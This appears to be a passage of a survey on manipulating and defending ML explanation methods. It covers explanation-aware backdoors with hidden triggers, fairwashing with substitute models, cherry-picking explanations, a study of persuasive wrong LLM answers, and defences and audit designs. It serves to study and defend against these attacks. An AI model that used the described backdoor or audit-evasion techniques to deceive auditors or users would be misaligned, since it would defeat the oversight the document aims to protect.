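Those networks give false maps all the time, so an auditor has many chances to catch one. A model with an explanation-aware backdoor behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in a photograph. The owner may be innocent if someone else supplied or altered the model. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) describes how attackers usually plant such a backdoor. They retrain the model slightly on examples that contain the trigger, paired with the labels and explanations they want.

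The known attacks differ in what the trigger changes:

| Attack | Label | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fooling | Stays correct | Becomes the one the attacker chose |
| Red herring | Becomes false | Points to something harmless |
| Full disguise | Becomes false | Stays as it would be without the trigger |

Explanation methods tend to highlight the trigger of an ordinary backdoor because the model has learned to rely on it. Analysts can use this to detect the attack. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) shows that a full disguise attack removes this clue. In its demonstration, the trigger changed the label to "automobile", but the explanation map still fit the original picture.

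A backdoor can also restore true explanations instead of hiding them. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* describes a network whose GradCAM maps are false unless a trigger is present. An owner could use the trigger to debug a model that misleads everyone else.

Random testing is a poor way to find a trigger. If one input in 10,000 contained it, an auditor who examined 1,000 inputs would have a 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5% chance of seeing it at least once. If the attacker waits until the audit is over to use the trigger, the auditor's chance is zero. Starting from inputs the model has mislabelled works better, so the operator should keep those inputs.

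On such an input, she can cover one small region at a time and ask for a new label. If covering a corner that the map marked as unimportant restores the correct label, the map has left out something that affected the model's output. This test requires only the input and the ability to query the model. It should work when the trigger is a compact patch, but may fail when the trigger is spread thinly over the whole image. If she can also get a copy of the model from before the suspected tampering, she can compare the two on the same inputs.

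### Showing the auditor a different model

A company can also leave its model unchanged and explain it with a substitute that looks fairer. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) named this practice and showed how a program can do it. In the paper's scenario, a company that fears an audit presents a short list of rules as a summary of its model. The rules reproduce most of the model's decisions but treat people more equally than the model does.

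Their program, LaundryML, searches for rule lists that make the following quantity small:

(1 − β)·m + β·u + λK

Here *m* is the share of people for whom the rules and the model disagree, *u* is the unfairness of the rules (the gap between two groups in how often they get a favourable decision), and *K* is the number of rules. The weights β and λ set how much fairness and brevity count. The program lists many good candidates, and the company picks the most convenient. Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on US census records from 1994 and on records of offenders in Florida, and found rules that closely matched the models but were considerably less unfair.

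A substitute model can look fair while agreeing with an unfair one on most decisions. Suppose a bank approves 60% of men and 40% of women. A substitute that approves an extra 20% of the women closes the gap. It agrees with the bank on 90% of decisions if half the applicants are women, and on 98% if a tenth are. The smallest share of decisions the substitute has to change is the gap times the smaller group's share of applicants. High overall agreement is therefore least reassuring when the disadvantaged group is small. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) studies this trade-off between agreement and unfairness in more detail.

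An auditor can check the cases where the substitute and the bank disagree. An honest simplification should err in both directions, but in this example every error involves a woman whom the bank refused and the rules would approve. To see this, the auditor needs the bank's actual decisions and each applicant's gender. With those, she can calculate the gap herself, without the bank's summary.

The bank can also fit a separate list of rules to each refused applicant. Each list has to give the right answer for only one person and look fair among people similar to her. Applicants can test for this by comparing their letters. If one letter gives an income below a certain level as the reason for refusal, but the bank has approved people below that level whose circumstances were otherwise similar, the rule in the letter is not the one the bank uses. This test doesn't require access to the model,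 but enough applicants have to cooperate.

### Picking the most convenient explanation

Explanation methods can disagree without any tampering, and a provider can also take advantage of that. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to a model's prediction of one person's income. SHAP gave a large score to feature 1 of 12, while another method, DiCE, ranked feature 9 highest.

The choice is even wider for counterfactual explanations, which state a change that would have reversed the decision. In the German loan data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 of these for each applicant. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a refused applicant that she would have got the loan if she had belonged to that group, or that she would have got it with twice the income. Both explanations may be true, but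 only the first would help her challenge the decision.

The advantage of choosing among explanation methods grows quickly with the number available. Suppose each method has an 80% chance of listing the embarrassing feature, independently of the others. With one method, the bank has a 20% chance of getting an explanation that omits the feature. With ten, the chance that at least one method omits it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Real methods share much of their calculation, so the true figure would be lower.

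A regulator could respond by fixing the method, the settings and the reference data for every bank, or by requiring a bank to disclose every explanation it computed. Bordt and colleagues accept part of the case for this, noting that researchers have found principled defaults for some of LIME's settings and that simple checks can exclude methods whose output doesn't depend on the model. They object that nobody can show which of the remaining methods is more correct, because there is no true explanation to compare them with. But fixing a method would stop a bank from choosing a different one for each applicant, even if the fixed method weren't the most correct.

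Even if the explanation method is fixed, the bank can still choose its model. Bordt and colleagues trained two kinds of model on diabetes data. The models made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations differed even for a person who got the same prediction from both. A bank could train several equally accurate models and keep the one with the most harmless explanations. If the method is published, the bank also knows exactly what to prepare for. Disclosure avoids that problem but relies on the bank to report everything it tried.

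Under either rule, an auditor could check whether the bank switched methods between applicants, changed its settings after a complaint or used unusual settings without a stated reason. She would need a log of the explanations the bank has issued, with their settings. To see what the bank left out, she would also need to run other methods on the model herself. Customers who see only their own explanations can check much less. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* reports experiments in which users would have needed an impractically large number of queries to detect manipulation.

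Bordt and colleagues conclude that a society unwilling to give the owner any discretion must forbid black-box models in such cases and require models that people can read directly. But a regulator who only wants to reduce that discretion could reasonably start with a fixed method.

### How readers respond to a persuasive falsehood

These manipulations matter only if people believe the result. *When AI Persuades* tested this on 205 people recruited from a US university and an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person saw 40 multiple-choice questions on subjects from medicine to law, each with an answer and an explanation written by a language model. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave a reason for the rating.

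About 65% of the ratings, for right and wrong answers alike, came from people who said they were judging the explanation. Their average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who said they had relied on their own knowledge were much better at telling the two apart, with average trust of 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

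The small gap between 4.53 and 4.59 is the study's main finding, but it overstates how easily people were fooled. People who noticed a mistake would often have given their own knowledge as the reason, which removed their ratings from that comparison. Across all the ratings, after allowing for the previous question, trust was 0.37 points higher when the answer was right, so people could tell the difference to some extent.

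People trusted right answers more than wrong ones mainly on easy questions, where average trust was 4.98 for right answers and 3.69 for wrong ones. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more. They also trusted wrong answers more in medicine and biology (5.10 to 4.76) and in business (5.07 to 4.56). In mathematics and logic, they trusted wrong answers a full point less than right ones. The most persuasive explanations combined citations or statistics with a neutral tone, much like an expert's report.

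The study has several weaknesses as a guide to real decisions. No participant saw an answer without an explanation, so we can't tell how much trust the explanations added. The researchers recorded ratings rather than what people would have done. The sample question was about trust in the explanation, but the paper treats the rating as willingness to rely on the answer. The participants were not professionals and had nothing at stake. Three-quarters of the answers they saw were wrong, far more than most working systems would produce. Trust declined slightly over the session, so a system that was rarely wrong might have kept more of it.

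An auditor can run the same kind of test on an explanation system before anyone depends on it. She shows its likely users a mix of right and wrong answers, each with the explanation the system would give, and measures whether they accept the right ones more often. She needs questions with known answers and the explanations users will see, but no access to the model. If users accept both equally often, the explanations aren't helping them catch errors. *When AI Persuades* also suggests, but didn't test, having software check every citation and figure in an explanation and mark the ones it can't verify. This would catch an invented source, but not a true statement chosen to distract from the real reason.

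## Hardening an explanation method and testing the result

Besides checking each explanation, an explainer can change the explanation method or the model to give an adversary less to exploit. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* reports an open debate about which one to repair. The answer depends partly on who is attacking. An operator who fears doctored photographs can retrain her own classifier, but an outside examiner can't retrain a bank's model and has little reason to trust the bank to do it.

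### Smoothing

In the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000 x₂), the gradient can change from (1, 10) to (1, −10) between nearly identical inputs. SmoothGrad deals with this by adding random noise to the input many times, calculating the gradient each time and averaging the results.

Averaging a wave cos(ωx) over Gaussian noise of width σ multiplies it by exp(−ω²σ²/2). Here ω is 1000, so noise of width 0.01 multiplies the second feature's slope by exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²². Both inputs then get the explanation (1, 0).

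That is the exact average, but software can only average a finite number of noisy copies. In this example, *n* copies leave a typical error of 7.1/√n. With 50 copies the error is about 1, as large as the first feature's true slope, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 5,000 copies. Each copy requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. Noppel and Wressnegger therefore prefer smooth units such as softplus, which need only one pass. Rieger and Hansen object in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* that this means classifying with one network and explaining another. An operator can avoid the problem by using the softplus network for both.

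Developers can also smooth a model during training by penalising large second derivatives, but this takes a lot of computation. They can instead penalise large weights, which also limits the curvature.

Smoothing removes real detail as well as false detail. Suppose a lending model penalises applicants in a narrow range of x₂, and the penalty follows a bell curve one-tenth as wide as the noise. Smoothing reduces the steepest slope of that penalty by 99%. An applicant could escape the penalty with a tiny change in x₂, but her explanation would barely show it. A model owner who knows the noise width can hide a real rule by making it narrow enough, so the explainer should report the noise width with the scores and directly test some changes smaller than that width.

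### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while they train it. They alter each training image to make the model fail, then train the model to give the altered image its correct label:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model, *x* an image, *y* its correct label, δ a change too small to notice and L a penalty for wrong answers. The inner "max" is the attacker's search, and the outer "min" is the training.

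This procedure concerns only labels. Hahnemann and colleagues asked whether it also protects explanations, specifically GradCAM heat maps from a small network (ResNet20) on CIFAR-10 pictures. They compared three groups of defences:

- PGD-AT, TRADES and MART are ordinary adversarial training. PGD-AT is the basic recipe above, TRADES also penalises any difference between the answers to the original and the altered image, and MART gives extra weight to images the model gets wrong.
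- X-PGD-AT, X-TRADES and X-MART add a penalty when the heat map moves. An older method, RAR, does much the same.
- ATEX and CRC also try to stabilise explanations, but they train on altered images that are not the worst an attacker could find.

They attacked every hardened network with five goals. One attack changed the label and kept the map. Two kept the label and changed the map, either into a square or into anything as different as possible. The last two changed both, with the same two aims for the map. No pixel value could move by more than 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. These are the results for the two attacks that aimed for a square, in percent:

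| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary images | Maps fooled, label kept | Maps fooled, label attacked | Labels still correct when attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| PGD-AT | 76.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 35.1 |
| TRADES | 79.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 31.5 |
| MART | 74.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 38.0 |
| X-PGD-AT | 71.0 / 77.8 | 99.9 | 0.5 | 26.0 |
| X-TRADES | 88.1 / 81.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 29.2 |
| X-MART | 83.5 / 80.4 | 69.2 | 0.0 | 29.5 |
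| RAR | 87.1 / 82.1 | 98.3 | 0.0 | 28.5 |
| ATEX | 87.8 | 30.8 | 22.2 | 3.7 |
| CRC | 77.2 | 38.4 | 31.1 | 1.3 |

(Four defences have two accuracies because the researchers trained a separate network against each attack.)

Ordinary adversarial training almost completely stopped the attacker from drawing a square in the heat map, although it does not use heat maps. When the attacker wanted any change to the map while keeping the label, it reduced the average squared distance between the old and new maps from 0.329 without a defence to about 0.02. When the attacker changed the label as well, X-TRADES did slightly better than all three ordinary methods.

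The labels are much less safe than the maps. Even with MART, 62% of the images in the last column got a false label, which would leave an analyst with a fairly accurate map of a wrong decision.

Training against one attack also protected networks against others. The ordinary methods trained networks only against label attacks, but those networks resisted attacks with all five goals. Networks trained against attacks that made the map highlight the left half of the picture also resisted attacks that highlighted the right half, which succeeded on at most 1% of maps. Training against attacks that keep the label was the exception. When an X-PGD-AT network had been trained this way against the square, an attacker who also tried to change the label could still make the square appear in the maps for 99.7% of images.

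Hahnemann and colleagues report that hardening reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 5 to 22 percentage points, though the smallest losses in their tables are about 4. The three ordinary methods lost 12 to 17 points. Losses this large are a serious drawback for a medical classifier, which will process far more ordinary images than doctored ones. The dedicated extensions also took about six times as long to train. The hardened network is a different model, and its heat maps for ordinary images have an average correlation of only 0.71 to 0.78 with the original network's.

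The evidence that ordinary adversarial training works is stronger than the evidence that its rivals fail. The study ran ATEX and CRC, which came from work on other explanation methods, with their published settings. A search for settings for X-PGD-AT, X-MART and RAR found none that gave satisfactory results against label-keeping attacks, but better settings might exist. The study covers one small network, one set of tiny images and one explanation method, partly because repeating it would take about 16,320 hours on high-end graphics processors. Hahnemann and colleagues expect the findings to hold for larger models but did not test this, and they don't know why training on labels protects the maps.

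Noppel and Wressnegger point out that any defence that keeps the explanation map stable helps an attacker who wants to change the label but not the map. The defender could instead require the map to change whenever the label does, but that would help an attacker who wants a different map, so she has to decide which adversary she expects.

### Combining several explainers

An explainer who can't retrain the model can average the maps of several methods. Rieger and Hansen averaged the maps from plain gradients, LRP and guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network. They first scaled each map so that its scores added up to 1. Their attacker could alter the image but not the network. He knew the network's weights, the three methods and their shares in the average, and he attacked the average itself. Over 100 images, the averaged map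 moved less towards his target than any single method's map did when he attacked that method alone.

Their argument for averaging assumes that a true explanation exists. In that case,

average error of the methods = error of their mean + spread between the methods

where all three terms are squared distances. Suppose a feature's true share is 0.5, and two methods give it 0.9 and 0.3. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, or 0.10 on average, but their mean of 0.6 has an error of only 0.01. If the methods give 0.9 and 0.7, the individual errors are the same, but the mean of 0.8 has an error of 0.09. That is worse than the better method on its own. Averaging works when the methods err in different directions, so an attacker who knows the whole set will try to push them all the same way.

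In the experiments, it seemed hard to fool several explanation methods at once with doctored images. Pictures that Rieger and Hansen had altered to fool guided backpropagation mostly failed to fool LRP. Noppel and Wressnegger report that attacks transfer more between methods of the same family, and when the attacker aims for transfer. A model's owner can fool several methods more easily, since the network that Heo and colleagues retrained to fool LRP usually fooled a gradient map too. Averaging the methods' maps therefore protects an operator against outsiders better than it protects a regulator against an owner. In both cases, the explainer should keep the separate maps, because the average hides sharp disagreements between them, which are a warning sign.

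### Asking more realistic questions

An owner can hide a biased model behind a harmless one if they can recognise the explainer's test queries. When Slack and colleagues used a detector that couldn't tell the queries from real records, LIME and SHAP both again ranked race as the most important feature. This suggests that making the queries more realistic would make the bias harder to hide.

Focused sampling uses a generator trained on real records, instead of random noise, to produce LIME's altered copies. Similarly, SHAP software can fill in "missing" features with knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial version of a feature that keeps its correlations with the other features but adds no information about the outcome.

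Realistic queries can reveal that a model relies on a proxy for gender, but they can also give credit to a field the model ignores. The bank's customer code, for example, always equals the applicant's gender (1 or −1). Suppose the bank's model outputs the code and ignores the gender field, and half the applicants have each value, so the average output is 0. For an applicant coded 1 on both, ordinary SHAP combines her gender with other people's codes, which creates impossible applicants, and gives gender a score of 0 and the code a score of 1. A sampler that respects the data generates only applicants whose gender and code match. Either value then determines the output, so SHAP gives each a score of 0.5 and gender reappears in the explanation.

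But the scores would also be 0.5 each if the model used only gender and ignored the code. Realistic sampling gives a feature credit for the information it carries, whether or not the model uses it. A regulator who suspects a proxy for gender may want this, but a developer looking for the faulty line in her model probably doesn't.

Another defence keeps the ordinary queries and looks for suspicious answers. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) uses anomaly detection based on nearest neighbours to check whether the model's answer is unusual for that kind of input. CAD-Detect uses this check to decide whether an attack is under way, and CAD-Defend uses it to improve the explanation during an attack. In the paper's experiments, the two programs detected the manipulation and recovered the features that mattered most. SHAP was easier to defend than LIME because its altered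 copies are more realistic. According to the paper, an owner who manipulates explanations only occasionally can be hard to catch, and thousands of queries may be expensive when the owner charges for access.

Realistic queries don't help much if the owner supplies the reference data. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022) describes a program that chooses which records to hand over to lower one sensitive feature's score. For each strength of manipulation, the program draws 100 trial samples and counts how often a statistical test would expose them. The attack applies to versions of SHAP that ignore correlations between features, including most of those in the standard software library. An auditor can prevent it by drawing the records herself from the full data.

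The owner can also tamper with the model's outputs. SHAP averages these outputs over groups of records, and an average stays the same when someone rearranges the numbers in it. *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (2024) exploits this by reassigning scores among people, and argues that such attacks are possible however the "missing" features are defined. If so, better sampling would not prevent them. In practice, SHAP software estimates its averages in ways that can still reveal some of the shuffling. The paper suggests checking the model for consistency. For example, an auditor could submit the same applicant in different batches and see whether her score changes.

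### Bounds that an attacker can't exceed

A certified bound is a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input smaller than a certain size, called the radius, can alter the explanation by more than a stated amount. Noppel and Wressnegger describe two kinds of certified bound.

In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant on each linear piece of the output. The radius is the distance from the input to the nearest edge of its piece, where some unit switches on or off. A unit that switches at w·x + b = 0 is |w·x + b|/‖w‖ away. At the input (1, 1), a unit that switches at 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 1 = 0 is 6/5 = 1.2 away, and one that switches at x₁ − x₂ + 0.1 = 0 is 0.1/1.41 = 0.07 away. If these are the only units, no change shorter than 0.07 can alter the gradient. A network with thousands of units usually has one that is close to switching, so the radius is often tiny.

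Smoothing provides the other kind of guarantee. If a feature's slope always lies between −M and M, averaging it over Gaussian noise of width σ limits how fast the average can change:

change in averaged slope ≤ 0.8 · (M/σ) · distance moved

In the sine example, M is 10 and σ is 0.01, so the attacker must move the input by at least 0.00125 to change the second feature's score by 1. Doubling the width of the noise doubles that radius but removes more detail. The true change is far smaller than the bound, which must cover every model with slopes in that range. A related result by Levine and colleagues guarantees how many of the top *k* features stay in the top *k* within a fixed radius. This guarantee is probabilistic because it relies on a finite number of noisy samples.

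Both results are about gradients. Many heat maps take absolute values or add up the scores for a pixel's colours, and Noppel and Wressnegger warn that the proofs don't automatically cover those steps. In 2024, they listed guarantees for methods not based on gradients as an open problem. A certificate also covers only altered inputs, so a bank could obtain one for a model it had built to mislead, and the certificate would guarantee that the misleading explanation is stable.

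### Adaptive tests

All the other defences need adaptive testing, because testing them against older attacks proves little. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it.

Researchers learned to insist on this after a series of defences against ordinary adversarial examples failed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a leading conference. Seven worked mainly by making the network's derivatives useless to an attacker's search, so the search failed even though harmful inputs still existed. They broke six of these seven completely and one partially. Where a defence had a step without a usable derivative, they used a smooth approximation of it to guide the search, much as attacks on explanations use softplus units. Where a defence relied on random choices,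 they averaged over them.

Florian Tramèr and colleagues then studied thirteen newer defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The designers of these defences knew about the earlier failures and had tried to test adaptively, but the team got past all thirteen. Different defences required different attacks, so a standard set of attacks cannot replace analysing each defence individually. In 2026, Hahnemann and colleagues still wrote that stronger or new attacks often fool hardened models. Adversarial training (the same method as PGD-AT) was one of the few approaches that the 2018 study found did not rely on useless derivatives.

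A test of an explainer could follow these steps:

1. Write down the threat model, and include the defence in what the attacker knows.
2. Attack the whole defended system. If it averages three methods, attack the average. If it uses random noise, average the attack over many draws.
3. Tune the attack again for each defended model, and give the attacker more steps than the defender used in training.
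4. Increase the number of steps until the results level off.
5. Try every goal in the threat model, with several target explanations.
6. Run attacks that don't use derivatives, and attacks that may change the input without limit. If the former do better than attacks with derivatives, or the latter fail, the search is probably broken and the defence may be weaker than it seems.
7. Report accuracy on ordinary inputs, the share of labels and explanations that the attacker changed, and how far the defence altered the explanations of ordinary inputs.
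8. Have someone other than the designer try to break it.

Step 4 matters more for explanations than for labels. In Hahnemann's experiments, the attack's effect on labels levelled off early, but the maps kept getting closer to the target for at least 200 steps. The final tests used 500 steps. A tester who stopped when the effect on labels levelled off would have overrated the defence. Step 7 guards against a method that returns nearly the same map for every image.

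If the adversary owns the model, testing the explanation method with changed inputs isn't enough. The testers should also give a second team full knowledge of the defence and have it build a model designed to mislead the explanation method.

Some published defences have faced at least part of such a test:

| Defence | How the attacker adapted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | Tuned the attack again for every hardened network | Maps held, but most attacked labels did not |
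| ATEX and CRC | Same | 22% to 38% of maps turned into a square |
| Average of three methods | Attacked the average itself, mostly with settings from earlier work | Moved less than any single method |
| Anders and colleagues' reduced gradient | Trained a dishonest model against the defence | Much harder to manipulate than the full gradient |

Ordinary adversarial training comes closest to passing. It also has the advantage of having been tested by people other than its inventors, whereas the average and the reduced gradient were tested by their own designers. But every attack in the study of adversarial training relied on the network's derivatives, so step 6 is still missing.

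### What a stable score still can't answer

Suppose a defence works perfectly and the applicant gets exactly the SHAP scores that the method defines. She still may not learn from them whether a higher income would help her. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for every attribution method that has two properties:

- It is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a baseline, such as the training data or an all-black image.
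- It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of one feature each, a feature's score is the one it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Their designers meant the properties as a sign of quality, but the properties also limit the information a score can carry. With a single feature and a baseline of 0, completeness forces the score to equal f(x) − f(0), however the model behaves between 0 and x.

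An applicant has x = 1, and two models could be scoring her. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B is f(x) = 4x up to x = 0.5 and f(x) = 3 − 2x beyond it, so it rises to 2 and then falls. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant, so the feature gets a score of 1 under either. If she raises x to 1.1, her result rises to 1.1 under A but falls to 0.8 under B. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features, because each feature in a sum gets the score it would get alone.

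Suppose the applicant has a rule for reading the score, and let *p* be the probability that she concludes "raising x will hurt" when the score is 1. She is right with probability 1 − *p* if the model is A and with probability *p* if it is B. These probabilities add up to 1 for any rule, just as they would if she tossed a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs of models exist for any two local behaviours she might want to tell apart, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing. Likewise, a score of zero doesn't show that the model ignores a feature. They cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted scores near zero as proof that certain entry criteria didn't affect patients' survival.

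The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the baseline includes values outside the range she is asking about, so that the model's behavior can change in between. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to contain models like B. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition because ReLU networks can represent any continuous piecewise linear function.

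The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues found that the methods also failed on average, both in a calculation for polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. Even if real models rarely behave like B, an adversary who owns the model can choose the worst case on purpose.

The theorem does not rule out every use of attributions. It does not apply to linear models, which can't bend the way model B does. A plain gradient, which is not complete, correctly describes the effect of an infinitely small change. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly, many times if necessary. In the example, two queries are enough, one at 1 and one at 1.1. Having many features requires more queries, and the method depends on honest answers. But the queries can stay close to a real applicant, which makes them harder for a dishonest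 owner to recognise.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result that applies even to very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also shows that scoring whole groups can succeed where scoring single features fails. A joint score for gender and the customer code would not show which of the two the bank uses, but it would stop the bank from hiding gender by moving weight from gender to the code.

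## Deciding what to keep secret and what to make verifiable

In an adaptive test, the attacker knows everything about the defence, but a real explainer can keep some things secret. Before relying on a secret, she should ask whether she could replace it after a leak. Her method is hard to replace, so she follows Kerckhoffs's principle and assumes the adversary already knows it. She can easily redo a random choice, such as which of several methods to run today. Private evidence, such as loan records whose correct answers she has collected herself, takes more work to replace, but she can collect a new set once the adversary has seen the old one.

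### A secret choice among five explainers

Suppose an examiner has five explainers, and the adversary can build a model that fools any two of them. If the adversary knows which one the examiner will use, he fools that one. If she draws one at random after he has finalized his model, she has a 60% chance of drawing one that he hasn't fooled.

The draw should give all five the same probability. If she uses a favourite 40% of the time and each of the others 15%, he will fool the favourite and one other, and her chance drops to 45%.

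Three independent draws, such as one for each of three decisions, all select fooled explainers with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%. For a single decision, she does better to draw without repeats. Two different explainers are then both fooled 10% of the time, and three different ones are never all fooled. She still has to work out which to believe. A set of three includes both fooled explainers 30% of the time, and if those two agree on the planted explanation, a majority vote will select it.

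Running all five explainers avoids this, because three are sound and only two are fooled. The sound ones may still disagree, as explanation methods often do without any tampering, but she no longer depends on a secret. Running all five is therefore better whenever she can afford it. The draw is for cases where she can't, because each explanation takes thousands of paid queries.

Keeping the choice of method secret doesn't help the defender if a single manipulation fools all five. Related methods create a milder version of this problem. Suppose three of the five use gradients, the other two use altered copies, and any manipulation that fools one method fools its whole family. The adversary will fool the larger family, so the defender has a 40% chance of picking a method that still works if she draws from all five at random, and a 50% chance if she first tosses a coin to choose the family.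 Heo and colleagues found that a manipulation can carry over from one method to another, so five methods may amount to only two or three independent ones.

The draw also stops being secret once she sends her first query. An owner who answers queries live could recognise LIME's altered copies, as Slack and colleagues' detector does, and switch to a model he has prepared for LIME. The 60% figure holds only if he can't change the model after the draw.

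### Evidence that the audited party lacks

Private evidence can help even when the owner recognises every query. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies a platform that gives its users one set of answers and the auditor another. The auditor sends a list of people and compares how often two groups get a favourable answer. The platform receives the whole list at once, knows it is being audited, and changes enough answers to close the gap.

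The auditor defends herself with a prior, which is the set of models she would reasonably expect from an honest platform. If the platform's answers fall outside this set, she calls it dishonest. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that this defence fails if the platform knows the prior. If the set contains a fair model, the platform can give that model's answers and appear both fair and honest. Checking answers against a public dataset therefore doesn't protect the auditor, because the platform can see the dataset too.

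In one proposal, an auditor privately collects the correct answer for each person on her list and accepts the platform as honest if its error stays below a threshold τ. The platform can't see her answers. Its best strategy is to change as few of its real answers as possible to close the gap. Some of those changes will usually be wrong, and the auditor detects the manipulation if they push the error above τ.

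Her chance of detection depends on τ, on the number of people on the list, and on δ, the distance from her correct answers to the nearest fair set of answers. If δ is zero, because the correct answers themselves show no gap, she never detects this manipulation. If δ equals τ, she always does. For values in between, the paper assumes that the platform's real answers are equally likely to lie anywhere within distance τ of hers. With δ at a tenth of τ, this gives her about a 20% chance with 100 people and 98% with 1,000. (These figures come from the geometry of the problem. The formula printed in the paper gives a probability above 1 for 100 people, apparently because of a sign error.)

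That assumption makes the auditor's job look easier than it is. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, nearly all the volume of a ball lies close to its surface, so the assumption puts almost every platform very close to the limit of permitted error. A platform with a more accurate model can change more answers before it reaches that limit. If its real error is 12% and the threshold is 20%, it can change 8% of its answers even if every change is a mistake. With two groups of equal size, that is enough to close a gap of 16 percentage points.

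The experiments were less encouraging than the theorem. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained models to predict employment from census records for Minnesota and to recognise attributes such as a smile in photographs of celebrities. To manipulate the answers, they used four published methods for making unfair models fairer, but applied them only to the audit list. The platforms could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. The researchers then set the threshold at the error of the best model they could train, and increased the list from 100 people to 5,000. For smiles, which are easy to recognise, the gap that a platform could hide shrank to zero. In the other three cases shown, a platform could still hide some of the gap at every list length tested.

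Private answers therefore help most on tasks where good models rarely make mistakes. With such a strict threshold, however, an honest platform with a slightly worse model would fail the test. The theory rules out false accusations only by assuming that the honest model always passes.

### The bouncer problem

A refused loan applicant usually has only one decision and one reason, without a random draw or a private dataset. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares her to someone turned away by a nightclub bouncer. A bouncer who rejects people for their skin colour won't admit it, and will instead give a reason that fits the person in front of him, such as her shoes.

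A remote service can automatically hide discrimination behind a false explanation. It makes the real decision with a discriminatory model, then finds a second model that ignores the forbidden features but gives the same answer for this applicant, and explains that one instead. Such a model always exists because it has to match only one decision, which half of all models that ignore the forbidden features would do. The applicant can check that the reason is true of her and consistent with the result, but the false explanation passes both checks. Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that no one can detect the lie from a single explanation.

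If the service uses a decision tree, it can cut the forbidden questions out of its explanation. Suppose the club admits people under 60 and turns away older people if they wear a disguise. A 62-year-old in disguise hears that the disguise was the reason, which is true but leaves out age. The lie becomes visible when a 49-year-old in the same disguise gets in.

Le Merrer and Trédan call two people an incoherent pair if they match on every permitted feature but get different decisions. No model that ignores the forbidden features could have produced both decisions, and every model that relies on those features has at least one such pair. Finding a pair therefore proves discrimination, but ruling discrimination out requires trying every possible input.

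To estimate how long the search might take, they trained 30 neural networks on the German loan data and treated four features as forbidden (employment, age, foreign status, and the combined feature of sex and marital status). They then replaced each test applicant's forbidden features with those of other real applicants. Changing all four reversed the decision in 4.25% of cases, while changing only sex and marital status reversed it in 0.27%. According to the paper, a tester would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident of finding an incoherent pair. But those numbers correspond to 99.9% confidence, and at the same rates 99% would require only about 106 and 1,700.

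Even 106 is too many for one customer, and a service can limit how many queries each person sends. An association of applicants could share the work, as groups that test nightclubs for discrimination already do by sending people who differ in only one respect. The method also requires the stated reasons to be rules that a single case can contradict. A loan to somebody with an income of 25,000 would disprove "We refuse everyone with an income below 30,000", but almost no comparison could disprove "Income was an important factor".

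### Binding the other side to one model

The bouncer's trick requires a new model for each person. A platform that deceives auditors needs at least two models. Cryptography can make the owner commit to one model in advance without revealing it to anyone.

The owner publishes a commitment, which is a short string that software computes from the model's weights. The string reveals nothing about the weights, and the owner can't later find different weights that fit it.

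A zero-knowledge proof then shows that a statement about the hidden contents is true without revealing them. In a standard example, Ana has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her colour-blind friend Ben. He puts them behind his back, secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. If Ana can see the colours, she always knows whether he swapped them. If she is bluffing, she is right half the time. A bluffer has about a one in a million chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row, and Ben still doesn't learn which ball is red. The proof works only because Ana can't predict the coin tosses.

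Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, apply both tools to LIME. In their system:

1. The bank publishes a commitment to its model's weights and to a random number. The general structure of the model is public.
2. The applicant sends her details and a random number of her own.
3. The bank's software adds the two numbers and uses the sum as the seed for LIME's altered copies.
4. The bank returns the decision, the explanation and a proof.
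5. The applicant's software checks the proof against the published commitment.

The bank fixes its number before it sees hers, so it can't try different seeds until LIME produces a convenient explanation. She can't steer the result either, because she doesn't know the bank's number.

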